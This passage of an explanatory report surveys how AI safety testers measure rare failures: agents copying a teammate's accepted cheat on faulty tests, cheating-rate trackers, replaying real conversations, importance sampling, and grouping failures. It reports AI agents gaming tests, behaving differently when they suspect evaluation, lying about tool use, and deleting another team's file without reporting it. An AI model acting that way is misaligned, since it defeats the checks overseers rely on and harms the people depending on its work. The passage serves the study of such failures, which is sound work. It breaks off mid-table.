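An agent that sees an accepted cheat can learn both that the system tolerates cheating and how to cheat. To separate these effects, Vaid kept the cheat the same and changed only its recorded outcome. When the cheat was labelled "accepted", 96% of agents copied it. This fell to 68% when the record also included an audit that had reversed the decision and penalised the cheat's author. Approval therefore affects whether agents copy a cheat, but so does seeing the method, since most agents still copied the cheat when they knew it had led to a penalty.

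In a related experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and decided whether to accept it. The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. A reviewer can therefore catch nearly every failure and still leave an example for other agents to follow.

Vaid also tested warnings. When the cheat had no label, cheating fell from 54 of 84 agents to 18 of 84 after an honest agent named the faulty test and the rule in the team chat. In a later experiment, 20% of agents cheated after a warning about an unlabelled cheat, but 82% did if the cheat had been accepted in the record.

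The effect varies between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 runs where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid cites another team's finding that the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so this may not hold in other settings.

How often agents cheat also varies between tasks. Vaid built networks of 256 agents in which each could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one agent that always cheated. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating grew from 11% to 30% over three rounds when honest agents stayed silent. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. All the experiments used programming problems with a faulty test, so they provide little evidence about how often agents would copy other kinds of violation.

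### Why tests of single agents miss this

A developer who tested gpt-5.6-luna alone, however many times, would have found a cheating rate of about 7%, because a lone agent never sees a teammate's work. A teammate's accepted cheat is a systematic gap in the test data, as entailment examples containing "sleeping" were in SNLI. Inspecting the model's weights or the rule against cheating would not have revealed the difference, because both were the same in the two settings. Vaid therefore recommends letting agents see one another's graded work during safety tests.

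Testing each task in a fresh conversation can also miss failures. Vaid gave some agents a second problem, with an empty record, in the same conversation. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, not much above the 32%. If the lender's agent will handle several applications in a row, the lender should also test it that way.

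There are far too many possible circumstances to test them all. A sensible first step is to list what the agent will encounter in use but not in the test, such as a deadline, a shared log, a colleague's message or a tool that returns partial results.

Testers can also vary the instructions. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models the same 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. The cheating rate fell from 33.0% with the original instructions to 8.5% with the strictest, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Some of the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web for solutions to probing the test's infrastructure, so counting only web searches would have overstated the improvement.

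For four models, a stricter prompt seemed to increase cheating. Some of these increases may be due to chance, because the 1,518 runs cover each combination of model, task and prompt only once, which leaves 23 runs for each model under a given prompt.

### How well scenario tests separate models

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker of its safety tests, one of which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

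Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 20 models on this test. These are some of the results, with the figure for Gemini 3.8 Flash coming from Faisal:

| Model | Average share of runs with cheating |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The large gaps are convincing. The score is the average over 25 scenarios, so one scenario can add at most 4 percentage points. Gemini 3.8 Flash must have cheated in at least 16 scenarios to reach 62.8%, so a few odd ones can't explain its score. But the gap between 0.8% and 1.1% could come from a handful of runs.

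The score is an average, so it doesn't show which scenarios the failures are in. A model that always cheats in two scenarios and never in the other 23 would get the same 8% score as one that cheats 8% of the time in every scenario.

Models differed much less in another set of tests. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, the UK's AI Security Institute ran each model 475 times on cybersecurity tasks. GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, differences small enough to be due to chance. The institute tested older models on different tasks and counted any step outside a task's permitted scope as cheating, so its rates shouldn't be ranked alongside Gray Swan's.

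Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train models on them. A model could still recognise that it is being tested, so a cheating rate of 0.8% could mean that the model rarely cheats in general, that it cheats less when it suspects a test, or a mixture of the two.

The rates also don't measure how often users will encounter cheating. A test of cheating needs scenarios with a tempting shortcut, and most ordinary tasks may not offer one. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 of the lender's tasks offers a shortcut, and that its agent cheats on those tasks as often as it does in the tracker. The lender would see about 628 cheats per million tasks with Gemini 3.8 Flash and about 8 with GPT-6.2 Astra. If 1 task in 10 offered a shortcut, both numbers would be a hundred times higher. The tracker doesn't measure how common such shortcuts are in the lender's work, so the lender would have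 to find that out from its own records.

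## Estimating how often a failure will occur in use

The deployment rate is how often a failure occurs among the inputs the model meets in real use. Let P(x) be the share of real inputs that are x, and p(x) the chance that the model fails on x. Then:

deployment rate = Σ P(x) · p(x)

A set of hard inputs contains each x in a different proportion, Q(x), so the model's failure rate on the set is Σ Q(x) · p(x). This second sum is larger, even though the model is the same, because the search favoured inputs on which p(x) is high.

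The two rates can be very far apart. Before a release, OpenAI runs the new model on a set called Challenging Prompts, which are real prompts that led earlier models to misbehave. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, compared the results with what the models later did in ChatGPT. These are the figures for hateful content:

| Model | Failure rate on hard prompts | Failures in use, per 100,000 responses | First rate divided by second |
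| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 11.7% | 11.4 | 1,026 |
| GPT-5.1 | 15.9% | 38.0 | 418 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1% | 17.8 | 118 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7% | 39.0 | 146 |

The ratio between the failure rate on hard prompts and the rate in deployment varies almost ninefold between model versions, so dividing the hard-prompt rate by a fixed number would not give the deployment rate. GPT-5.1 failed on the hard prompts nearly three times as often as GPT-5.4, yet the two models produced hateful content at almost the same rate in use.

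### Importance sampling

If the tester knows how much the search favoured each input, a correction is possible. Importance sampling multiplies each failure by P(x)/Q(x), the ratio of its frequency in use to its frequency in the search:

estimated rate = (1/N) · Σ fail(xᵢ) · P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ)

Here N is the number of tests, and fail(xᵢ) is 1 if the model failed on test i and 0 if it passed. Suppose 100 of 10,000 tests fail, an uncorrected rate of 1 in 100, and each failing input was 1,000 times more likely to come up in the search than in real use. Each failure then counts as 1/1,000, so the estimated rate in use is 100 × 0.001 / 10,000, or 1 in 100,000.

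With 100 failures of equal weight, chance would usually move the estimate by no more than 20% either way. Ordinary testing would need about 10 million tests to find that many, so the search has reduced the number of tests by a factor of 1,000.

The weights can also differ between groups. Seasonal workers make up 2% of the lender's applicants, but a tester worried about them might draw 500 at random and compare them with 500 other applicants. If the model is wrong about 250 of the seasonal workers and 20 of the others, the raw failure rate is 27%. Each seasonal worker has a weight of 0.02/0.5, or 0.04, and each of the others has a weight of 0.98/0.5, or 1.96. The corrected rate is (250 × 0.04 + 20 × 1.96) / 1,000, or 4.9%.

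For most searches, nobody knows these weights. The loan officer who wrote thirty pairs of applications about irregular pay can't say how much more common such applications are in the test than in real life. When an auditor model writes a message, a program can calculate how likely the auditor was to write it, but not how likely a real user would be to send it. The correction works best when the randomness comes from the model's own responses, because a program can calculate the probability of any response under both the original model and an altered one.

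### When the search misses a kind of failure

Suppose that the failures in the first example are only one kind, and that a second kind occurs in 4 of every 100,000 real uses, so the true total is 5 in 100,000. If the search draws failures of the second kind 100 times less often than real use does, the expected number of them in 10,000 tests is 0.004.

About 249 out of 250 such searches will find no failures of the second kind, and the tester will report a rate of 1 in 100,000, a fifth of the true rate. In the remaining search, one failure of the second kind appears with a weight of 100, and the estimate rises to about 1 in 100. Statisticians call the method unbiased because the average over many searches is correct, but a tester who runs one search will almost certainly get the wrong answer. The average is also wrong if the search can never produce failures of the second kind.

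The search results don't reveal this problem. In the example, the 100 failures found all have the same weight, which looks ideal. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) warn in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that well-behaved weights are not proof that a search has covered every route to a failure.

### Measuring a rare failure on one prompt

Yang and colleagues try to reduce the risk by training a copy of the model to fail more often without settling on a single way of failing. Their method has four steps:

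1. Choose a signal that rises as the failure gets closer. If the failure is an agent that gains extra permissions and deletes important data, the signal might be the probability of the delete command.
2. Adjust the copy's weights to raise this signal, with a penalty for moving away from the original model's probabilities.
3. Strengthen the penalty if the importance weights become too uneven, and relax it if they are more even than necessary.
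4. Draw fresh responses from the copy and apply the importance-sampling formula.

The signal may also be high for some harmless responses, such as delete commands that the agent has no permission to carry out, but these only waste samples. A signal that is low for some kinds of failure is more dangerous, because the copy may rarely produce those failures.

Yang and colleagues tested the method on more than 300 rare events, most of them the appearance of a particular token (a word or part of one). They chose token appearances because their true probability can be calculated precisely. For tokens with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even including the computation used to train the copy.

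After training, 128 responses from GPT-2 were enough to bring 95% of estimates within a factor of about 16 of the truth, on average, for events rarer than 1 in 10 million. That is imprecise, but ordinary sampling would need about 100 billion responses to measure a probability of 1 in a billion to within 10%. The largest model tested had 2.6 billion parameters. The appearance of a token also supplies an obvious training signal, unlike a failure such as deceiving a user.

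Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, make a suppressed failure common again without training a new copy of the model. They compare the model before and after safety training, then use Goodfire's amplification method to exaggerate the difference in reverse. An amplification of −1 gives the safer model, 0 gives the model before safety training, and higher values give models that fail more often.

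They don't rely on importance sampling alone to get back to the original rate. As amplification increases, the logarithm of the failure rate often rises in a straight line until failures become very common. If P(α) is the failure rate at amplification α, and s is the slope there, the rate at a lower amplification β is given by

log P(β) ≈ log P(α) + (β − α) · s

In one example, 124 of 1,024 responses (12.1%) failed at an amplification of 4.5. If the slope were 1.7, the estimated failure rate for the safer model, whose amplification is 5.5 units lower, would be about 1 in 95,000.

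Measuring the slope would normally take several batches at different levels of amplification, but Reichherzer and colleagues get it from one batch. They calculate how quickly the probability of each failed response changes with amplification, then average over the failures to get the slope. They choose the level of amplification by measuring how far the model's outputs have shifted, which doesn't require labeling failures.

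They tested both ways of using the batch, extrapolation and importance sampling, on a version of Qwen3-8B trained in secure coding. The table shows six of the twelve longer programming targets. Coverage is the share of the target model's known failures whose code also appeared among the amplified failures. An estimate of 1 matches the direct count exactly.

| Coverage | Extrapolation, relative to direct count | Importance sampling, relative to direct count |
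| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 1.31 | 0.013 |
| 0% | 0.86 | 11 |
| 12% | 0.12 | 0.041 |
| 90% | 5.03 | 1.32 |
| 97% | 1.88 | 1.08 |
| 100% | 1.21 | 0.94 |

In the example with a second kind of failure, importance sampling with no coverage gave an estimate almost 80 times too low in one case and 11 times too high in another, where a single rare failure with a huge weight dominated the estimate. With nearly full coverage, it was more accurate than extrapolation. However, a tester can't use coverage to choose between the methods, because calculating it requires the direct count that both methods are meant to replace. A large disagreement between their estimates is still a warning that at least one is wrong.

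For 37 of the 41 targets, which included shorter pieces of code, the extrapolated estimate was within a factor of three of the direct count, at failure rates as low as a few in 100,000. All the tests used one model and fixed prompts. The method needs full access to the token probabilities of both versions.

A third approach leaves the model unchanged. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, start many responses at once and give each an equal weight. At intervals, a program groups the unfinished responses by how likely they seem to end in failure. It then copies responses in sparse groups and drops some from crowded ones, keeping each group's total weight the same. If it replaces one response of weight 0.001 with ten copies, each copy has a weight of 0.0001. The model continues each copy separately, and the final estimate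 is the total weight of the responses that fail.

This estimate is unbiased no matter how the program groups the responses, but poor grouping can make it useless. In a test with toxic stories, random grouping gave an estimate of zero in 91% of runs. Grouping by the model's internal activity early in the response and by a toxicity score later on worked better. The best version's average estimate was within 1% of the reference value of 1.24 in 100,000, while the averages for two methods that sample from an altered distribution were off by 10.5% and 34.7%.

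That ranking is uncertain. The reference value comes from about a million ordinary responses, which at this rate contain only about 13 failures, so it could easily be off by more than a quarter. Estimates from individual runs also varied by more than the probability being estimated. Liu and colleagues report that this version was about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling, compared with an 800-fold gain for rare tokens.

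The method has a clearer advantage when the definition of failure changes, as it often does after developers read examples. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after collecting the samples, which raised the true rate on one prompt from 4.4 to 28.9 in 100,000. Reusing their samples gave estimates between 28.5 and 33.0. The other two methods gave 11.3 and 12.1, because their samples were concentrated on failures under the narrower definition and included few of the newly counted stories.

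### Forecasting the worst of many queries

These methods measure how often a failure occurs on one prompt. A deployed model receives many different prompts, and it may fail most often on one that nobody tested. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* uses a much smaller sample of prompts to estimate how often the model will fail on the worst one.

The method starts with the elicitation probability p, the chance that one response to a given query shows the failure. Two queries may both produce a harmless response when tested once, although one has a failure probability of 1 in 50 and the other 1 in a billion. Sampling many responses, or calculating the probability of a particular harmful one, can distinguish them. The method then converts p into a score:

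ψ = −log(−log p)

The logarithms are natural. The score rises with p and maps the range from 0 to 1 onto the whole number line, which makes the highest values easier to extrapolate.

Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives three possible shapes for the upper tail under fairly general conditions. The researchers assume one of these, the Gumbel distribution, for which

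S(ψ) = 1 − exp(−e^(−(ψ − μ)/β))

where μ and β set its position and width. When ψ is large, the term e^(−(ψ − μ)/β) is small. Since 1 − e^(−ε) ≈ ε for small ε, the logarithm of S is then approximately a straight line:

log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b, with a = −1/β and b = μ/β

The tester fits this line to the ten highest scores. In a test of 1,000 queries, the highest score has an estimated S of about 1/1,000 and the tenth highest about 10/1,000. To forecast the worst of n queries, the tester looks for the score that only one query in n exceeds. Call it Q(n). Setting S to 1/n gives

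−log n = a · Q(n) + b, so Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a

(The paper prints log n − b in the last step, a sign slip.) Converting the score back gives the forecast probability, exp(−e^(−Q(n))). With a = −1 and b = −8, Q(n) is simply log n − 8:

| Number of queries | Q(n) | Forecast failure probability of the worst query |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | −1.09 | 5% |
| 10,000 | 1.21 | 74% |
| 100,000 | 3.51 | 97% |

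A developer who tested 1,000 queries would probably find none that usually fail. If the same line holds up to 100,000 queries, at least one of them will fail almost every time.

The line also gives the share of queries above any chosen threshold. For example, a failure probability of 50% corresponds to a score of 0.37, and the line gives a share of about one query in 4,300 above that score. The chance of at least one failure across all queries also depends on the many queries with small failure probabilities. If each of 100,000 queries has a failure probability of 1 in 100,000, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

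### How good the forecasts are

The researchers generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They tested up to 1,000 of them and used the results to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 others. In most cases, they measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time overall, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000.

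The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so the forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must often have been very far off. The absolute errors were small, averaging less than 2 percentage points, because the probability of any exact sentence is usually tiny. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude.

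Underestimates are the more dangerous errors because they could falsely reassure a developer and lead them to release an unsafe model. The tail forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

In a smaller experiment that was closer to real use, the researchers collected 100 to 500 complete responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 queries, and counted a response as a failure if it contained a key piece of harmful information. They forecast correctly 75% of the time whether the worst query's failure probability would exceed 50%.

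With only ten points, a small error in the slope can change the forecast greatly. Suppose the worst of 1,000 queries has a failure probability of about 2 in a billion. The forecast for the worst of 100,000 queries is then 82% if the slope a is −1, but 14% if a is −2.

The method also assumes that the tested queries come from the same distribution as the queries in use. Attackers who adapt to the model would break this assumption, as would customers who start using it for something new. The researchers checked forecasts for at most 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested, so a forecast from 1,000 queries to a billion would go far beyond their experiments.

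Other recent work tries to measure these rare cases instead of extrapolating to them. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) estimates how often random inputs make a small model choose a particular next token, when the true probability is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Importance sampling based on a search through possible inputs often found no cases of the rarest events and so gave an estimate of zero.

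Their alternative breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. If one in ten inputs gets past a first threshold, and one in ten of those gets past a second, then one in a billion gets past nine such thresholds. At each threshold, a program drops the cases that fall short, copies the rest and varies the copies slightly. Parulekar and Liu vary the model's internal activity instead of the text because it is easier to make a small change to a number than to a sentence.

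Parulekar and Liu's method usually avoided estimates of zero and was less biased than an older method that also works on internal activity. The older method tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest events, but its errors vary less from one token to another. The new method usually did better when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, while the older one did better when underestimates counted much more. The models had at most four layers, so these results are weak evidence of how either method would perform on a current chatbot.

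### Replaying real conversations

For failures that aren't extremely rare, a developer with an older model already in use can estimate the deployment rate more directly. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) introduced Deployment Simulation, which keeps real conversations fixed and changes the model:

1. Sample recent conversations with the old model at random, and cut each one off after a user's message.
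2. Have the new model write the next response.
3. Search the responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
4. Use judge models to measure how often each known kind occurs. This is the forecast.
5. After the release, apply the same judges to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

Because step 1 samples real use, the forecast needs no importance weights. Williams and colleagues studied about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 categories, including hateful content, made-up facts and lying about tool use. The data left out business customers, programming agents, conversations with attachments and users who had not let OpenAI use their data to improve models.

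Deployment Simulation usually predicted correctly whether a failure would become more or less common. Among types of prohibited content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it predicted the right direction in 12 of 13 cases (92%), while the Challenging Prompts did so in 7 (54%). Over all 27 cases, including those with smaller changes, Deployment Simulation was right in 20 and the Challenging Prompts in 16.

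The two methods were compared on only thirteen cases and differed on five. Three of the five concerned extremism, where the hard prompts had produced no failures with either the old or the new model and so predicted no change. The other two concerned help with violent wrongdoing. The result is good evidence that the hard prompts missed some changes, but weak evidence of how large the advantage would be in other categories.

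According to OpenAI, the forecast rates had a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 6.7. For GPT-5.4, some forecasts were much better than assuming that the rate for GPT-5.2 would continue, and some were much worse:

| Failures per 100,000 responses | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.2's rate | Observed for GPT-5.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
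| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 25.0 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 25.1 | 17.9 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 36.5 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| Made-up facts | 127.2 | 267.7 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 11.0 | 35.2 |

### Where replay failed

Before running their test, Williams and colleagues predicted that Deployment Simulation would beat the assumption of unchanged rates, but the results did not support this. The simulation was more accurate in 11 of 20 categories, though its average score was slightly worse, and the one-sided p-value was 0.66.

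The simulation did better than an assumption of no change in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. This grouping favours the simulation, because assuming no change must be wrong by at least that factor in the first group. The developer also doesn't know before a release which categories will change that much.

Some of the forecasts in this test were also made after GPT-5.4 was released. Williams and colleagues registered a first set in March 2026, then improved the simulation after the release and registered a new set in April, before anyone on the team had looked at the results. They later corrected two mistakes, both of which had favoured their method. After the corrections, their method forecast rates better than the Challenging Prompts in 6 of 9 categories, down from 8, and they no longer treat this advantage as a confirmed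 prediction.

The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 responses, and the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Assuming no change from GPT-5.2's rate would have been wrong by a factor of about 3.

To find out why, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. A perfect simulation would have reproduced the rate observed in use, since neither the model nor the conversations had changed. For the categories with the largest errors, most of the error also appeared in this replay, and it came from differences between the simulation and the real product, including the software that generated the responses and the behaviour of tools. Without those differences, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.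 OpenAI says that it has since fixed the software mismatch, but it has not yet published new forecasts that show the improvement.

The same failure also provides some evidence for replay. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and an automated search of the simulated responses would have found it before that release. Williams and colleagues established this only after the release, and only for a single, fairly common failure, so their result doesn't show how often such a search would find others.

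OpenAI also doesn't expect replay simulations to measure failures that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure at that rate could occur 12,500 times a day, based on the 2.5 billion daily ChatGPT messages that Liu and colleagues cite.

The limit is higher for a kind of failure that nobody is tracking, because someone has to notice a pattern. The search of about 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations after release found no new kinds of misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues calculate that it should have found any kind that occurred in at least 1 in 35,000 responses, but they assume that the search never overlooks a kind that appears ten times or more.

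Finally, past conversations may not resemble future ones. If the lender advertises to seasonal workers and their share of applicants rises from 2% to 6%, the model's total error rate rises from 4.9% to 6.8%, though the model hasn't changed. The lender can correct for this by giving past seasonal workers three times as much weight, but only if it anticipates the change. A new tool or a more capable model may attract requests unlike any in the past data, and reweighting can't account for those.

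### Whether the model can tell that it is a replay

Replay has an advantage over invented scenarios, which models often recognise as tests. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete conversations and asked whether each was real or part of an evaluation. They also checked its written reasoning for metagaming, their term for thoughts about how someone might be grading or overseeing it.

| Source of the conversation | GPT-5.2 classified it as a test | Reasoning included metagaming |
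| --- | --- | --- |
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.12% |
| Deployment Simulation | 5.1% | 0.08% |
| Traditional evaluations | 98.9–100% | 0.8–76% |

In the traditional evaluations, obvious signs such as exam-style questions often revealed that the model was being tested. The replayed conversations had no such signs, because real people had written every user message. The similar rates for real and replayed conversations suggest that evaluation awareness had little effect on the forecasts, though the model could still recognise a replay in ways that neither measure detects.

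Agents are harder to replay because the files and websites they act on may have changed. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had a language model invent the results of tool calls, as the auditor does in Petri. They gave this model much more to work with than Petri's auditor has: the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, examples of past tool results, and read-only access to online services.

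The researchers tested this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's own staff had used coding agents. A second language model, the judge, compared each simulated session with the real one and judged which was real. It chose wrongly 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no extra information, and 49.5% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing, when the simulator had all of it. The simulator and the judge were both versions of GPT-5.4, and the researchers had adjusted the simulator's instructions over several rounds to fool that judge, so a different judge might identify the real sessions more often.

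People outside OpenAI don't have its conversations, so Williams and colleagues also replayed 100,000 from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 using OpenAI's recent data. With the public conversations, they correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate of a given failure 63.9% of the time, while guessing would be right 50% of the time. An outside auditor could use these conversations to compare models roughly, but not to estimate a rate precisely.

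### Why developers need both replay and search

Replay estimates how often a failure will occur if people keep using the product as they do now, while an adversarial search looks for any input on which the failure can occur. A good result on one does not make up for a bad result on the other.

Replaying a million conversations would probably miss a failure that occurs once in 10 million. A search might find it in an afternoon, but would not show whether it occurs once in 10 million conversations or once in 10 billion. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* points out that a search can also find failures so rare that no user will ever encounter them, and can miss common ones if it doesn't cover the inputs that cause them.

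The two methods work best in sequence. If a tester finds through a search that the lender's model mishandles irregular pay, they can write a rule that detects the failure and apply it to a random sample of past applications. They can also begin with a replay and, if it turns up a few strange refusals, start a search from those applications to find the conditions that make such refusals more common.

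When a known failure is too rare for the replay, Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more of the conversations in which it seems likely, then correcting for the oversampling. The lender could replay every past application with irregular pay but only one in 50 of the rest, then count each failure among the rest 50 times. This is importance sampling again, with weights that the lender knows exactly because it chose them. The lender should replay enough ordinary applications to notice if the failure also occurs among them, since each failure found there will add 50 to the estimated total.

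## Choosing which failures to fix, and testing the fix

After a search and a replay, the lender might have found 600 failures. Correcting those 600 decisions would not help the next applicant with the same problem. The developers need a short list of causes, with an estimate of how many applicants each one affects and how badly.

They should remove duplicates first, because a search that builds on its earlier finds tends to produce the same failure many times. If 400 of the 600 failures are rewordings of 20 applications, the lender has 220 distinct failures. Without this step, the biggest group may only reflect where the search spent its time. A program can find most rewordings by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts or pictures so that similar ones get similar numbers.

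### Grouping failures in pictures

Software can group the rows of a table by splitting on its columns, but a photograph has no columns. Singla, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction*, present a method called Barlow that creates them:

1. Run every picture through a second network, trained to withstand small computed changes, and record the features in its last internal layer. People can recognise the features of such networks more easily than those of ordinary ones.
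2. Take one class of object and keep the 20 features that reveal most about whether the classifier under test fails.
3. Fit a small decision tree that predicts failures from those features.
4. Show people the pictures in which a chosen feature is strongest, with heat maps and exaggerated versions, so that they can name it.

A standard classifier got 30.9% of purse pictures wrong. Its error rate was 41.8% on the pictures where one feature was weak, and those pictures accounted for 64% of all its errors on purses. Visualisations suggested that the feature was the buckle.

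Barlow ranks groups by multiplying each group's error rate by its share of all errors. This gives 0.27 for the purses with little sign of a buckle and 0.08 for the other purses. A tiny group scores low even if the classifier fails on all of it, and so does a large group with few errors.

The decision tree finds only a correlation, since pictures without a visible buckle may also be darker or show the purse from further away. A tester could cover the buckle in pictures the classifier gets right and see whether it starts to fail. If it does, the developers could hide buckles in some training pictures, as Singla and Nushi's team suggest, so the classifier has to learn other signs of a purse.

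*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) also automates the naming. It uses embeddings, such as CLIP's, that place pictures and phrases in the same space. It looks for regions where pictures resemble one another and the classifier makes the same kind of error, then names each region with the closest phrase.

The Domino paper ran 1,235 tests with photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity, each containing a group of inputs on which the model was known to do badly. Domino found the group in 36% of the tests, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods, and produced its exact name in 35%. Because it missed the group in almost two thirds of the tests, a developer who runs such a tool and finds nothing has little evidence that the model has no such group.

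In some of the planted groups, between 1% and 30% of the examples had wrong labels. Developers who find a group like that should correct the labels, because training the model harder on the wrong ones would make it worse.

### Grouping a language model's failures

Grouping failed prompts by their wording tends to sort them by topic. All the chemistry questions end up together, whether the model misread the question or slipped in the arithmetic. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeLLM*, therefore include the error itself:

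1. A language model compares the wrong answer with the right one and describes what went wrong.
2. An embedding model converts the question and this description into numbers. A clustering program finds dense groups and leaves isolated failures out.
3. For each group, the program selects a few failures from the centre and a few from the edge. It pairs each failure at the edge with the most similar question that the model got right.
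4. A language model reads this selection and describes what the failures share.

The pairs keep the description from becoming too broad. Suppose a group contains ten refused applicants, all seasonal workers. "Seasonal work" fits all ten, but it also fits the most similar approved applicants, whose agency pays them every month, so "months without wages" is the better description.

*ProbeAgent* (2026), which covers failures by agents, compares each group of failures with similar failures outside it. It accepts a description of the group only if it fits every failure inside and none of the nearest ones outside, and otherwise leaves the group unresolved. This comparison shows whether two groups have different causes. Comparing failures with successes helps show when a failure occurs.

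Vague names can undo this work. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) sorted failed conversations between agents into 16 groups and banned its naming model from using words such as "verification" and "communicate", which would have fitted nearly every group. The resulting names were more like "moved without confirming layout". In *Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data* (2026), a model compares each new failure with the existing causes and opens a new group only if none fits.

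Developers who test many models can also group tasks by which models fail them. *FailureScope* (2026) found that this produced clearer groups than grouping tasks by their text. The groups still overlapped heavily, with a separation score of 0.119, where values near 0 mean overlapping and 1 means fully distinct.

### Checking that a group is not a coincidence

With enough candidate descriptions, some will match a cluster of errors by luck. Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, test for this with a procedure called JANUS. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to answer 160 questions about documents full of linked tables. Its error rate was 7.5% when finding the answer took one lookup and 65% when it took three.

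JANUS starts with a fixed list of yes/no properties, such as "needs three lookups", and splits the questions in half. On one half it measures the gap in error rate between questions with and without each property. It then shuffles the yes/no labels at random to make decoys, whose gaps can only be due to chance. For a given minimum gap, the estimated share of false findings is:

(number of real properties × share of decoys that pass) / number of real properties that pass

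Suppose there are 10 properties and 200 decoys, and 8 decoys (4%) have a gap of at least 25 points. At that rate, an average of 0.4 of the 10 real properties would reach 25 points by chance. If 6 reach it, the estimated share of false findings is 0.4/6, or about 7%, which is within the 10% that JANUS allows. JANUS then checks those 6 properties on the other half of the questions, where the gap must be in the same direction and at least 10 points.

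Six properties passed. Five of them involve the three lookups, so those five probably reflect one cause. None passed on samples from two public benchmarks, but those samples were so small that JANUS would have an 80% chance of confirming a true gap only if it were about 36 to 47 points, depending on the sample. It would nearly always miss a 10-point gap. Benjamini–Hochberg, a standard correction for testing many hypotheses, selected the same six properties and produced fewer false findings in simulations, so developers can use it instead. The second half of the data was useful with either method.

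If a group survives, the developer still needs to edit inputs to show that the shared feature causes the failures. *TRUE* (2026) adds the suspected difficulty to problems the model solved and removes it from problems it got wrong. The lender could do the same by concentrating an approved applicant's yearly income in nine months and spreading a refused applicant's income over twelve. Karvonen and colleagues use a report format that lists each supported cause beside the edit that demonstrated it, followed by the refuted causes and the edits that had no effect. Listing the refuted causes saves the next developer from testing them again.

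### When the judge is wrong

The groups and their sizes depend on correctly identifying which outputs are failures. For language models, a judge model often does this. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on attempts to draw harmful responses from language models. Only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Many of the others used a definition from earlier work or left the definition to the judge.

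Wan and colleagues then gave eight automatic judges the same 1,040 responses by two older models to harmful requests. One of the researchers labelled all the responses by hand. These are the shares that different judges counted as harmful:

| Judge | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
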